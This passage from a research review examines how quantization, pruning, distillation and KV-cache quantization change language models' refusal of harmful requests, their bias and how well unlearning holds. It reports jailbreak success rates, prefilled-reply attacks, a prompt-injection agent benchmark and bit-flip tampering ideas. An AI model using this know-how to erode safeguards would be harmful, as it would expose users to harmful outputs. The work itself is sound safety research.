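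| Model | Method | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |

This quality score measures how closely a reply resembles a reference text, so a rise of 8 points does not mean the model became more capable. But a developer who relied on the score would probably have approved all seven versions.

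Compression methods that use a similar number of bits can also differ widely in their effect on refusal. Q4_K_M, a roughly 4-bit format popular on personal computers, never changed a model's refusal rate by more than 2.7 percentage points, while AWQ changed one model's rate by 57 points.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization reduced harmful compliance in one model and increased it in another. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. But the 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was no better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B did not change significantly on the jailbreak prompts. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, however, its 4-bit version produced harmful content 24.2% of the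 time, up from 18.0% at full precision. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Verdicts on individual prompts change much more than overall rates. In Kaya's second test, 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on between 3% and 10% of prompts, depending on the model, without significantly changing any model's overall rate. Changes in one direction roughly cancelled changes in the other. A study that counts only lost refusals will therefore exaggerate the harm.

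Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, concluded that compression systematically degrades safety. They tested six models on 100 harmful prompts after 8-bit quantization, 4-bit quantization, and pruning of 10% or 20% of the weights. Up to 14% of prompts went from refusal to compliance. But they also reported how many verdicts changed in either direction, and subtracting the lost refusals from that total gives the number of new refusals. In 4-bit Llama-3.2-1B, 21 verdicts changed and five were lost refusals, so 16 were new refusals and total refusals rose by 11.

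By the same calculation, refusals fell in six of the 24 compressed versions, stayed level in six and rose in 12. The largest fall was five prompts. These results do not show a systematic loss of refusal, though the calculation assumes that both figures are shares of all 100 prompts, as the whole-number percentages suggest. The results are also imprecise, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which can appear in a harmful answer that comes with a warning.

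Incoherent output can also be mistaken for lost safety. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B complied with 57% of harmful requests at full precision and 78% after a simple form of 4-bit quantization. However, 42% of the quantized model's replies were repetitive to the point of incoherence, up from 3%, and its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%. Compliance changed less in the larger Qwen3-4B. It was 14.7% at full precision, 19.0% after the same 4-bit method, and 11.0% with AWQ.

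### Bias after quantization and pruning

Compression can also make models more likely to guess based on a stereotype. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, asked three models 12,148 questions that the accompanying text does not answer. A question might ask which of two people is bad with technology when the text gives only their ages. The right answer is always "unknown". They asked each question five times and selected those where the full-precision model never chose the stereotype. The table gives the share of these questions where the quantized model chose it at least once.

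| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Choosing questions on which the full-precision model never picked the stereotype inflates the effect, because the model can only get worse on them. On questions where it had nearly always picked the stereotype, 3-bit quantization reduced the rate from 96% to 71%. Over all the questions, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. A model that guessed at random among the three options would pick the stereotype 33.3% of the time, so added randomness could account for much of the increase, but not all of it, because Mistral-7B exceeded the random rate at 3 bits.

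In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Rath and Maliakkal ran the same test on pruned models. One of their methods was Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input. When Wanda removed half of Mistral-7B's weights, stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%. Guessing doesn't explain the rise, because 52% is well above the random rate, and neither does a general loss of language ability, because perplexity increased by only 3.5%. The same pruning barely changed the bias of Gemma-2-9B or Phi-3.5-mini.

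At 70% pruning, all three models gave stereotyped answers 33–41% of the time, and 47–59% of previously unbiased questions received at least one. But perplexity had risen by 63–657%, and most scores were close to the random rate, so these results are weaker evidence of a specific loss of safety than Mistral's result at 50% pruning.

### Comparing the three kinds of compression

von Rad and colleagues compared seven techniques in work published at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing. The table gives the safety and reasoning scores of each compressed model as a percentage of the original's. The safety score also penalizes needless refusals.

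| Method | Llama-3.1-8B safety | Llama-3.1-8B reasoning | Qwen-2.5-7B safety | Qwen-2.5-7B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda pruning, any half of the weights | 101 | 40 | 77 | 79 |
| Wanda pruning, 2:4 pattern | 96 | 31 | 89 | 51 |
| SparseGPT pruning, any half of the weights | 101 | 48 | 78 | 76 |
| SparseGPT pruning, 2:4 pattern | 99 | 30 | 92 | 47 |
| AWQ quantization, 4 bits | 98 | 87 | 93 | 95 |
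| GPTQ quantization, 4 bits | 84 | 81 | 87 | 99 |
| SmoothQuant quantization, 8 bits | 102 | 88 | 96 | 97 |
| Minitron distillation, fewer layers | 86 | 47 | – | – |
| Minitron distillation, narrower layers | 84 | 61 | – | – |
| Low-Rank Clone distillation | – | – | 72 | 57 |

Quantization gave the most consistent results, with average safety scores of 95 for Llama and 92 for Qwen. The results of pruning depended heavily on the model, averaging 99 for Llama and 84 for Qwen. The distilled models did worst, with an average of 85 for Llama and a score of 72 for the only Qwen model. But only three distilled models were tested, and their developers had also made the network smaller, so distillation may not be the cause of their low scores.

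Removing whole layers seems to be more dangerous than removing scattered weights. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that small models from several families refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts before layer pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Retraining that included safety examples made a pruned Qwen model behave like the original, which had refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Another retraining method, without safety examples, left it refusing 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. The choice of retraining data can therefore determine how safe the final model is, which makes it hard to infer anything about redundancy from a retrained model.

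Distillation can weaken safety even when the student keeps all its components. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that shorten a model's written reasoning without shrinking the model. In Qwen3-8B, one distillation method reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 68.8% to about 58%, although multilingual accuracy improved. Adding "Be concise." to the system prompt, with no change to the weights, reduced the share to 63.0%. The other two methods tested on Qwen3-8B reduced it to about 65%, but one of them, designed to take safety into account, raised the share from 71.5% to 82.2% in a related model.

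Two other studies found similar results. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* found that distillation on harmless tasks made students better at the tasks but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students became less safe after learning from the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini, even though jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. Evidently, what a student learns can weaken its refusals even if distillation removes no redundancy.

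### What each explanation predicts

These behavioural results are consistent with lost redundancy, but also with four other explanations. More than one could be true, and different models may fail for different reasons.

| Explanation | Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Lost redundancy | Compression disables backup components that would have supported refusal. | Self-repair of refusal falls, and restoring the backups restores refusal. |
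| Erased training | Rounding removes the small weight changes made by safety training. | The model behaves more as it did before safety training, and larger changes survive better. |
| Fragile signals | Refusal depends on a few directions that noise easily drowns out. | Protecting those signals restores refusal, even if everything else stays compressed. |
| Unsuitable calibration data | The sample text used in compression contains no harmful requests. | Adding harmful requests helps, and methods that use no sample text avoid the problem. |
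| General decline | The model gets worse at everything. | Safety falls in step with other abilities. |

### Reversing the rounding error

Kaya ran the most informative causal test of weight quantization. Rounding a weight from 0.83 to 0.8, for example, introduces an error of −0.03. Kaya made a mirror-image model by reversing every error, so this weight becomes 0.86 and each weight is exactly as far from its original value as in the quantized model. Kaya also made six models with random errors of the same size, three by shuffling the real errors among nearby weights and three by drawing new ones.

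| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply started for it | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding errors | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The numbers are percentage-point changes in harmful compliance. Reversing the quantization errors reversed the estimated effect in both models. If quantization weakened refusal by damaging backups, we might expect the reversed errors to weaken it too, since they disturb every component as much as the original errors do.

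To estimate how much is due to damage in general, suppose that each shift is the sum of a part $s$ that depends on the direction of the errors and a part $d$ that does not. The real errors then produce $s + d$ and the reversed errors produce $-s + d$, so

$$d = \frac{\text{real shift} + \text{reversed shift}}{2}.$$

For Qwen2.5-3B, $d$ is +1.6 points and $s$ is +4.6. For Llama-3.2-3B, $d$ is −3.3 and $s$ is −7.0. A loss of backups for refusal should make $d$ positive, but $d$ is small in Qwen2.5-3B and negative in Llama-3.2-3B, so lost redundancy is unlikely to be the main cause of either shift.

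The shifts also grew almost in proportion to the size of the errors. Half-sized errors made Llama-3.2-3B comply 5.8 points less often, while its ability to predict text hardly changed. If backups had held refusal steady until the damage became too great, half-sized errors should have had little effect. This is weaker evidence than the reversal, though, because prompts with different breaking points could still produce a smooth average.

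Kaya applied these controls to only two small models, and in Llama-3.2-3B the effects of the six random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Kaya's test would also not detect a loss of backups that left refusals unchanged at first but made the model easier to break later.

### Does rounding erase safety training?

Safety training makes many small changes to a model's weights, and the rounding done in quantization could undo them. In an example from *DAQ* (2026), training raises a weight from 5.0 to 5.3, and rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 5.0. If this happens to most of the changed weights, the quantized model should behave much as it would have without the safety training.

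The best evidence for this comes from unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so it no longer reproduces certain information. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning methods usually change the weights as little as possible to protect the model's other knowledge. Rounding to 4 bits may then give most weights the same values as it would have before unlearning, while 8-bit rounding has smaller steps and can often preserve the changes. Earlier research found that quantization could restore up to 83% of the unlearned information, according to *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025).

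Unlearning edits should survive quantization if they are large enough. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates unlearning in selected layers and measures the fraction of edited weights that round to a new value. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method that unlearns by altering a model's internal representations, and the unlearning persisted at 8 and 4 bits.

But the size of the changes may be only part of the explanation. *DurableUn* (2026) compared seven unlearning methods and found that the method that was best at forgetting at full precision was the most fragile at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reduced the recovery of forgotten knowledge by steering training towards weights where small disturbances, such as rounding, matter less.

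A change can persist after rounding even if most of the affected weights round to the same values as before. Suppose the rounding step is 1 and training adds 0.01 to each of 10,000 weights. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, about 100 of them will cross a boundary and move by a full step, while the rest will round as before. The total change is about 100 both before and after rounding, so rounding preserves the change on average but makes it much noisier.

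*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) found this kind of survival in models that were fine-tuned to acquire a particular preference and then quantized with two 4-bit methods. Both methods preserved more than 99% of the fine-tuning change along its original direction, but they had opposite effects on the preference. Quantization can therefore change a trained behaviour without erasing the training. However, this result concerns a preference rather than refusal, and nobody has shown that safety training survives equally well.

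Kaya's results fit erasure for only one model. If rounding partly undid safety training, reversing the rounding errors should strengthen it, and doing so did make Qwen2.5-3B less compliant. But Llama-3.2-3B refused more after quantization, the opposite of what erasure predicts. A more direct test would compare each quantized chat model with its version from before safety training. Rath and Maliakkal suggest that quantization returns models to stereotypes from their original training, but they did not test those earlier versions.

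### Lost refusals without lost components

A transformer stores information about earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing it for each new token. For each earlier token, every layer stores keys, which help determine how much attention the token receives, and values, which contain the information to pass on. The cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, so developers often quantize it.

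Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found that quantizing the cache can eliminate most of a model's refusals, even though it removes no component and changes no weight. They tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and measured the share of refusals that turned into compliance. Qwen-2.5-7B began to collapse at 6 bits and lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% at 4 bits, and DeepSeek-7B lost 51.6% at 3. Gemma-2-9B was almost unaffected at 3 bits but lost 91.8% at 2.

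The problem also occurs in ordinary use. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one of the 8-bit cache formats in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

Xu and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a few directions that carry a weak signal. Let $\alpha$ be the average strength (squared size) of the signal in the safety directions divided by the average strength in all directions. If noise is spread evenly, then

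$$\text{SNR}_{\text{safety}} = \alpha \cdot \text{SNR}_{\text{all}},$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the same rounding noise is 100 times larger relative to the safety signal than to the average signal. Perplexity depends on all the directions, so it could stay nearly constant while refusal fails. In Mistral-7B at 4 bits, perplexity rose by only 3%.

The damage also depends on how the quantizer sets its steps. A key or value vector has many channels, which are its individual numbers, and a few channels vary far more than the rest. Suppose one channel has a range of 16 and a channel that carries the safety signal has a range of 1. If they share a 4-bit scale with 15 steps, each step is about 1.07, larger than the safety channel's entire range. With its own scale, the safety channel would have steps of 0.067. Separate scales remove the following fraction of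 the squared rounding error in the safety channels:

$$1 - \frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{R^2}.$$

Here $\overline{R_S^2}$ is the average squared range of the safety channels and $R$ is the largest range of any channel. In the example, the result is $1 - 1/256$, or 99.6%. If the safety channel had a range of 15, separate scales would remove only 12%, and keeping the vulnerable layers at full precision would be better.

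The researchers compared two remedies. One kept the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits, and the other gave each group of 64 channels its own scale. The table shows the share of refusals lost.

| Model and precision | No protection | First two layers at 16 bits | Separate scale for each 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
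| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, protecting two of the 28 layers restored almost all refusals, even though the other 26 still had a 4-bit cache. In a separate test, quantizing the first layer's cache to 3 bits and leaving every later layer at full precision turned 68.8% of refusals into compliance. So the later layers could not make up for bad information from the first layer, and moderate damage to the later layers mattered little when the early information was good. If the later layers contain backups for refusal, losing those backups did not cause the collapse in refusals.

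This shows that refusal can fail even when no backup is deleted. Backups may still matter, because backup heads also read from the cache and the same rounding can temporarily disable them. In other models the vulnerability is spread across more layers. For 33 of the 48 layers in Yi-1.5-9B, quantizing that layer alone turned more than 10% of refusals into compliance. These layers aren't redundant, since a fault in any one of them can break refusal.

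The evidence for the proposed geometry is good but incomplete. Xu and colleagues measured how much separate channel scales reduced the damage in each model's most sensitive layer, and used the result to choose a remedy. The remedy chosen this way restored 97.2% of lost refusals in a model family they had not studied before. But they did not always follow their stated rule. For example, under the rule they should have protected the most sensitive layer of Yi-1.5-9B as well as using finer scales, but they used only finer scales.

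The geometric account also explains weight quantization less well. Kaya's random errors had an average effect on refusal close to zero, though they should have consistently weakened it if any noise could mask it. Kadadekar found that the refusal direction in every quantized model stayed closely aligned with the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, whether or not refusals had collapsed. Neurons associated with safety had 39% more rounding error than others, but this did not identify the dangerous models either.

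### Calibration data without harmful requests

AWQ, GPTQ, Wanda and SparseGPT all run sample text through a model to decide which weights matter most. Developers usually use ordinary web text for this calibration. If the text contains no harmful requests, the weights that produce refusals may seem unimportant. As *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* points out, a method that is optimized only to match the original model's outputs on such text does not specifically protect refusal.

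This might explain why AWQ and GPTQ damaged refusal so much more than Q4_K_M in Kadadekar's tests, because Q4_K_M can work without calibration text. But other comparisons are evidence against this explanation. Kaya's main 4-bit method used no calibration data and still shifted two models. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama-3.2-3B. Agnihotri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B complied with harmful requests less often with AWQ than with the simpler method.

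*Q-realign* (2026) varied the share of harmful requests in the calibration data and found that safety got worse when that share fell below 75%. However, the method used harmful requests to train for safety and harmless ones to reproduce the original outputs, so changing the mixture also changed the training goal. A clean test would keep the goal the same and change only the text.

Calibration data can affect other abilities. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated pruning with mathematics and science problems, the pruned Llama model's score on a mathematics test rose from 36.9% to 55%. The same approach did not significantly improve quantized models. Unsuitable calibration data may therefore be a better explanation for failures after pruning than after quantization.

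### Does safety just decline with everything else?

A general decline in ability does not seem to be the main reason compressed models become less safe. Across the 17 compressed models that von Rad and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04, which is practically zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, pruning in the 2:4 pattern damaged reasoning more than unrestricted pruning did but preserved more safety. Xu and colleagues found that a 3-bit cache raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B to 31, yet only 1.7% of its refusals turned into compliance.

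A correlation near zero does not rule out an effect of general decline, because decline can change safety scores in both directions. A damaged model may fail to recognize a harmful request, or it may try to comply and fail. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports many cases of the second kind. GPTQ reduced the average harmfulness of a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.70 to 0.10 on one set of jailbreaks, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 47% to 27%. The compressed models mostly tried to answer and produced nothing useful, and they rarely refused more often than before compression.

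QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, was largely an exception. After GPTQ quantization, it did better on one mathematics test, and its harmfulness score on the same jailbreaks rose from 1.24 to 1.72. But harmfulness does not always rise with ability. On a second set of jailbreaks, the quantized Llama model became more harmful even though it had got worse at mathematics. Each set had only 50 prompts, so small differences are weak evidence.

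General decline is a good explanation for Qwen3-1.7B at 4 bits, and probably for the heaviest pruning in Rath and Maliakkal's study. It may also explain Qwen-2.5-7B's collapse under cache quantization. At 6 bits, its perplexity rose about 1,800-fold and its instruction-following score fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral-7B is better evidence of a specific loss of safety, because its refusals weakened while its perplexity hardly changed.

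### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have compared self-repair of refusal in the same model before and after compression, so the link between lost self-repair and weaker refusal seems untested. Li and colleagues state that pruning removes redundant pathways that protect a model, but they measured only the model's replies and the uncertainty of its first token. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* mentions that self-repair may limit the effect of ablating attention heads, but does not measure it. Gupta and colleagues measured repair under compression, but on the indirect object identification (IOI) task rather than refusal.

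Researchers could use existing tools to test whether lost redundancy weakens refusal in compressed models. They could start with a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, where Prakash and colleagues found dormant features that support refusal when the active ones fail. They could suppress the active features in the original and compressed versions, then measure how much refusal the dormant ones preserve in each. Once they had identified the main components, Gong and colleagues' conditional method could help them find the backup components.

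A smaller repair effect in the compressed model would still not be enough to show that lost redundancy weakened refusal. The active features might have weakened too, or the dormant ones might be receiving corrupted information. Researchers would also need to restore only the backups to full precision and check whether refusal recovered, then restore an equal number of unrelated components for comparison. If refusal recovered only when they restored the backups, that would be direct evidence that lost redundancy was the cause.

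## Are compressed models easier to tamper with or to break under distribution shift?

A compressed model can refuse harmful requests as often as the original and still be closer to failing. This weakness could show up under tampering, which changes the model itself (for instance, through further training or edits to its weights), or under distribution shift, which changes only the inputs.

There is little evidence on either question. In one test, a partly quantized model tolerated hardware errors better than the original did, but the test measured accuracy rather than refusal. In another study, some 4-bit models lost more safety in Korean and Arabic than in English. Neither study checked whether the models had lost backup components.

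### What a fair tampering test needs

The natural experiment is to apply the same later change to a model and its compressed version, then compare how much safety each one loses. If $A$ is the attack success rate before the change and $A'$ the rate after it, the extra loss in the compressed model is

$$(A'_{\text{compressed}} - A_{\text{compressed}}) - (A'_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{original}}).$$

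Suppose the original goes from 2% to 12% and the compressed model from 20% to 30%. The compressed model ends up 18 points worse than the original, but both got worse by 10 points, so the extra loss is zero.

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B before and after giving it extra safety training. The noise raised the model's attack success rate from 10.7% to 16.7% before the extra training and from 6.7% to 12.0% after it. The training therefore lowered the rate by 4.7 points with noise, but it also lowered it by 4.0 points without noise. This suggests that the training mostly made the model safer to begin with and did little to help it withstand the noise.

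Subtracting each model's starting attack success rate only partly corrects for a difference in those rates, because a 10-point rise from 2% may not mean the same as a 10-point rise from 40%. Ideally, the two models would start with about the same rate.

The later change also has to be equally large in both models. The same amount of fine-tuning could move a small model's weights further, relative to their size, than a large model's. Researchers could match the changes by their effect on the weights or on how well each model predicts ordinary text, and report whether the result depends on which measure they use.

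Finally, the experiment needs an uncompressed small model as a control, since small models may be fragile anyway. In Li and colleagues' tests, four-bit quantization changed the refusal verdict on 21% of prompts for Llama-3.2-1B and 6% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that size helps within the Llama family. Across families, the smaller Gemma-2-2B changed on only 5% of prompts and the larger Mistral-7B on 18%, so the control should come from the same family as the compressed model.

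The control's training matters too. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained thousands of models with up to about a billion parameters, many of them on simulated hardware that randomly zeroed small blocks of weights. Models trained without faults did badly when faults appeared later, and more training data sometimes made their predictions worse. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the one used in training, and beyond a certain size, larger ones lost a smaller share of their capacity. A small control trained on much less text than the compressed model could therefore look sturdier for reasons unrelated to compression.

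### Noise and fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues also quantized Llama-3-8B, so rounding can be compared with random noise. Task accuracy in the table is an average over 11 general tests, and the attack success rate comes from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Change to Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | Task accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% |
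| Mild weight noise | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% |
| Stronger weight noise | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% |
| Activation noise | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduced task accuracy about as much as adding mild noise to them, and raised perplexity less, but it weakened refusal more. Two other ways of scoring the replies gave the same ordering. This fits Kaya's finding that the direction of rounding errors matters as well as their size.

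The two rows with a perplexity of 13.9 are hard to compare directly because their task accuracy differs. Accuracy was much lower after quantizing both weights and activations than after adding the stronger weight noise, so some of the gap in attack success could reflect broader damage to the model. One level of activation noise that lowered accuracy about as much as this quantization also produced the same attack success rate.

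Liu and colleagues compared quantization with noise as alternatives. To test whether quantization makes a model easier to tamper with, they would have had to add the same noise to the quantized model too.

The order of steps causes a similar problem in tests of fine-tuning. In one test, *Q-resafe* (2025) fine-tuned models at full precision, quantized them and then measured their attack success rates. This can show whether the harm from fine-tuning persists through quantization, but not whether fine-tuning removes refusals more easily from a model that is already quantized.

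A direct test would be to fine-tune the original, the compressed version and the small control on the same harmless data, and track how often each one refuses harmful requests during training. Developers usually fine-tune a 4-bit model by training a small set of added full-precision weights, so the other models would need the same training. Lost redundancy would be a good explanation if the compressed model lost its refusals faster than both the original and the control, and if restoring its backup components for refusal to full precision slowed the loss more than restoring unrelated components did.

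### Hardware faults

Bits in computer memory occasionally flip, and the effect on a weight depends on how the model stores it. In float16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into 32,768. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range, the same flip gives about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. If the model stores the weight as a 4-bit integer with steps of 0.1, flipping one bit of that integer changes the weight by at most 0.8.

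As this arithmetic suggests, Huang, Di and Li (2026) found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that models recovered best from faults when they used quantized integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. They also compared Phi-3.5-mini before and after switching one type of layer to 8-bit integers, disturbing a calculation while the model was producing the first token of its answer.

| Test | Version | Accuracy without fault | Accuracy with fault | Loss (points) |
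|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Original | 85.2% | 81.8% | 3.4 |
| ARC | Partly quantized | 84.4% | 83.0% | 1.4 |
| BoolQ | Original | 84.0% | 79.4% | 4.7 |
| BoolQ | Partly quantized | 82.9% | 81.7% | 1.2 |

The two versions started about equally accurate, and the quantized one lost less than half as much accuracy from the same number of faults. But integers limit the size of each error, so its faults were probably much smaller, and the result doesn't show that it had more redundancy. ARC and BoolQ test question answering, and refusal may respond differently to faults.

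Li and colleagues instead expect low precision to make models more sensitive to faults, because each bit matters more when a weight has fewer of them. For random errors, the measurements are better evidence than this argument. Deliberate tampering could still do more damage in a quantized model. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) points out that many quantized weights share a scale, so an error in the scale distorts all of them. Random faults will rarely hit a scale, so their average effect gives little indication of what a deliberate attack could do.

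Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one random weight of models with 27 to 30 billion parameters, running as tool-using agents. One benchmark measured the attack success rate, which is how often the agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Among runs in which the agent still completed its task, faults changed the average rate by at most 1.6 points in each of the three models.

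The researchers then picked one single-weight fault that had caused such a failure and repeated the whole benchmark with it. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43%, and in one group of tasks from 57% to 92%, while the agent completed its tasks slightly more often than before. This fault was not typical, since the researchers chose it for its effect. But the result suggests that a comparison should count how many weights in each model are this critical, because an average would not reveal that number. Rubey and colleagues did not test compressed versions.

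### Shortcuts in distilled models

A model that recognizes harmful requests in several ways should do better when one clue is missing. Suppose a teacher refuses requests about weapons because it recognizes the intent to hurt someone. If every such request in the distillation data contains the word "weapon", a student can match the teacher perfectly on that data by reacting to the word. The student would fail to refuse only when a user describes the weapon without naming it. Researchers call the tendency to learn the easiest rule that fits the training data simplicity bias.

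Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, tested this with strings of bits. The teacher had learned a hard rule. It used part of each string to work out which other bits to check, then reported whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. The researchers varied how many of the distillation examples also contained a much easier clue. Students still learned the hard rule when some examples lacked the clue, although they needed more training as the clue became more common. When every example contained the clue, they never learned the hard rule, even though the teacher used only that rule.

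This is good evidence that matching a teacher's outputs does not guarantee matching how the teacher produces them. In a related test on images, students relied on the position of a patch of random pixels and largely ignored the picture, but the teacher had the same bias, so distillation did not cause it. A distillation method that also matched the teacher's internal features reduced the copying of such shortcuts, but it also lowered accuracy by around 40% within the available training time.

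Wu and colleagues used students of the same size as their teachers, so the students missed the hard rule because of their data, not because they had too few components. A distilled model that fails on unfamiliar requests may have lost a pathway for the same reason, without losing any backup heads. In that case, adding components would not help. The experiments used small networks and artificial data, and Wu and colleagues caution that the results may not generalize.

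Older work on ordinary classifiers also found that compression sometimes does hidden damage. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) found that distillation could make text models less robust to unfamiliar data. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) found that compressed image classifiers could keep almost the same overall accuracy while getting worse at a small set of unusual images. But *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer et al., 2021) showed that, with the right pruning method, image networks could become more robust to corrupted pictures than the full-size originals.

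### Refusal in other languages

Languages that are rare in safety training are a natural way to test whether refusal still works under distribution shift. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that uncompressed models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with little training data. Their internal activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal was weaker. Strengthening it restored refusals, and the languages with the least data needed the most strengthening.

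Safety guardrails are not always weaker in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Any study of compression therefore has to measure each original model in each language.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) compares responses to the same set of harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic, before and after 4-bit quantization. The table gives the share of safe responses in each language.

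| Model | Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| | AWQ | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| | GPTQ | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-7B | Original | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| | AWQ | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| | GPTQ | 93.4% | 43.9% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| | AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| | GPTQ | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |

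The clearest case is Qwen under GPTQ, which lost 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic while its English result hardly changed. A developer who tested only in English would have missed these drops. The GPTQ result for Llama is much weaker evidence, because the model's accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions also fell, from 76.5% to 34.7%.

A model can give fewer safe responses without giving more harmful ones. Al Hakim and colleagues put irrelevant and nonsensical replies in a separate category, so a model that had become worse at Korean would also give fewer responses counted as safe. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that quantization lowered Qwen 3.5 4B's accuracy by only 1 point on commonsense questions written in Swahili, but by nearly 12 points on questions translated into Swahili. A study of refusal should therefore include harmless requests in the same language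 and check the translations.

One possible reason refusal might suffer more outside English is that the sample text that guides AWQ and GPTQ may be mostly English, which could lead them to protect English better. The 8-bit methods changed Qwen's results by at most 2.2 points in any language, but they also round more finely, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the sample text.

A weaker signal could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal exceeds 12, and a harmful request produces a signal of 20 in English and 14 in Korean. If compression weakens every contribution by 20%, the signals fall to 16 and 11.2. The model still refuses in English but complies in Korean, though it has lost no backups. Lost redundancy would also fit the results if backups matter mainly when the main signal is weak. Al Hakim and colleagues measured only the responses, so their results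 can't distinguish between these explanations.

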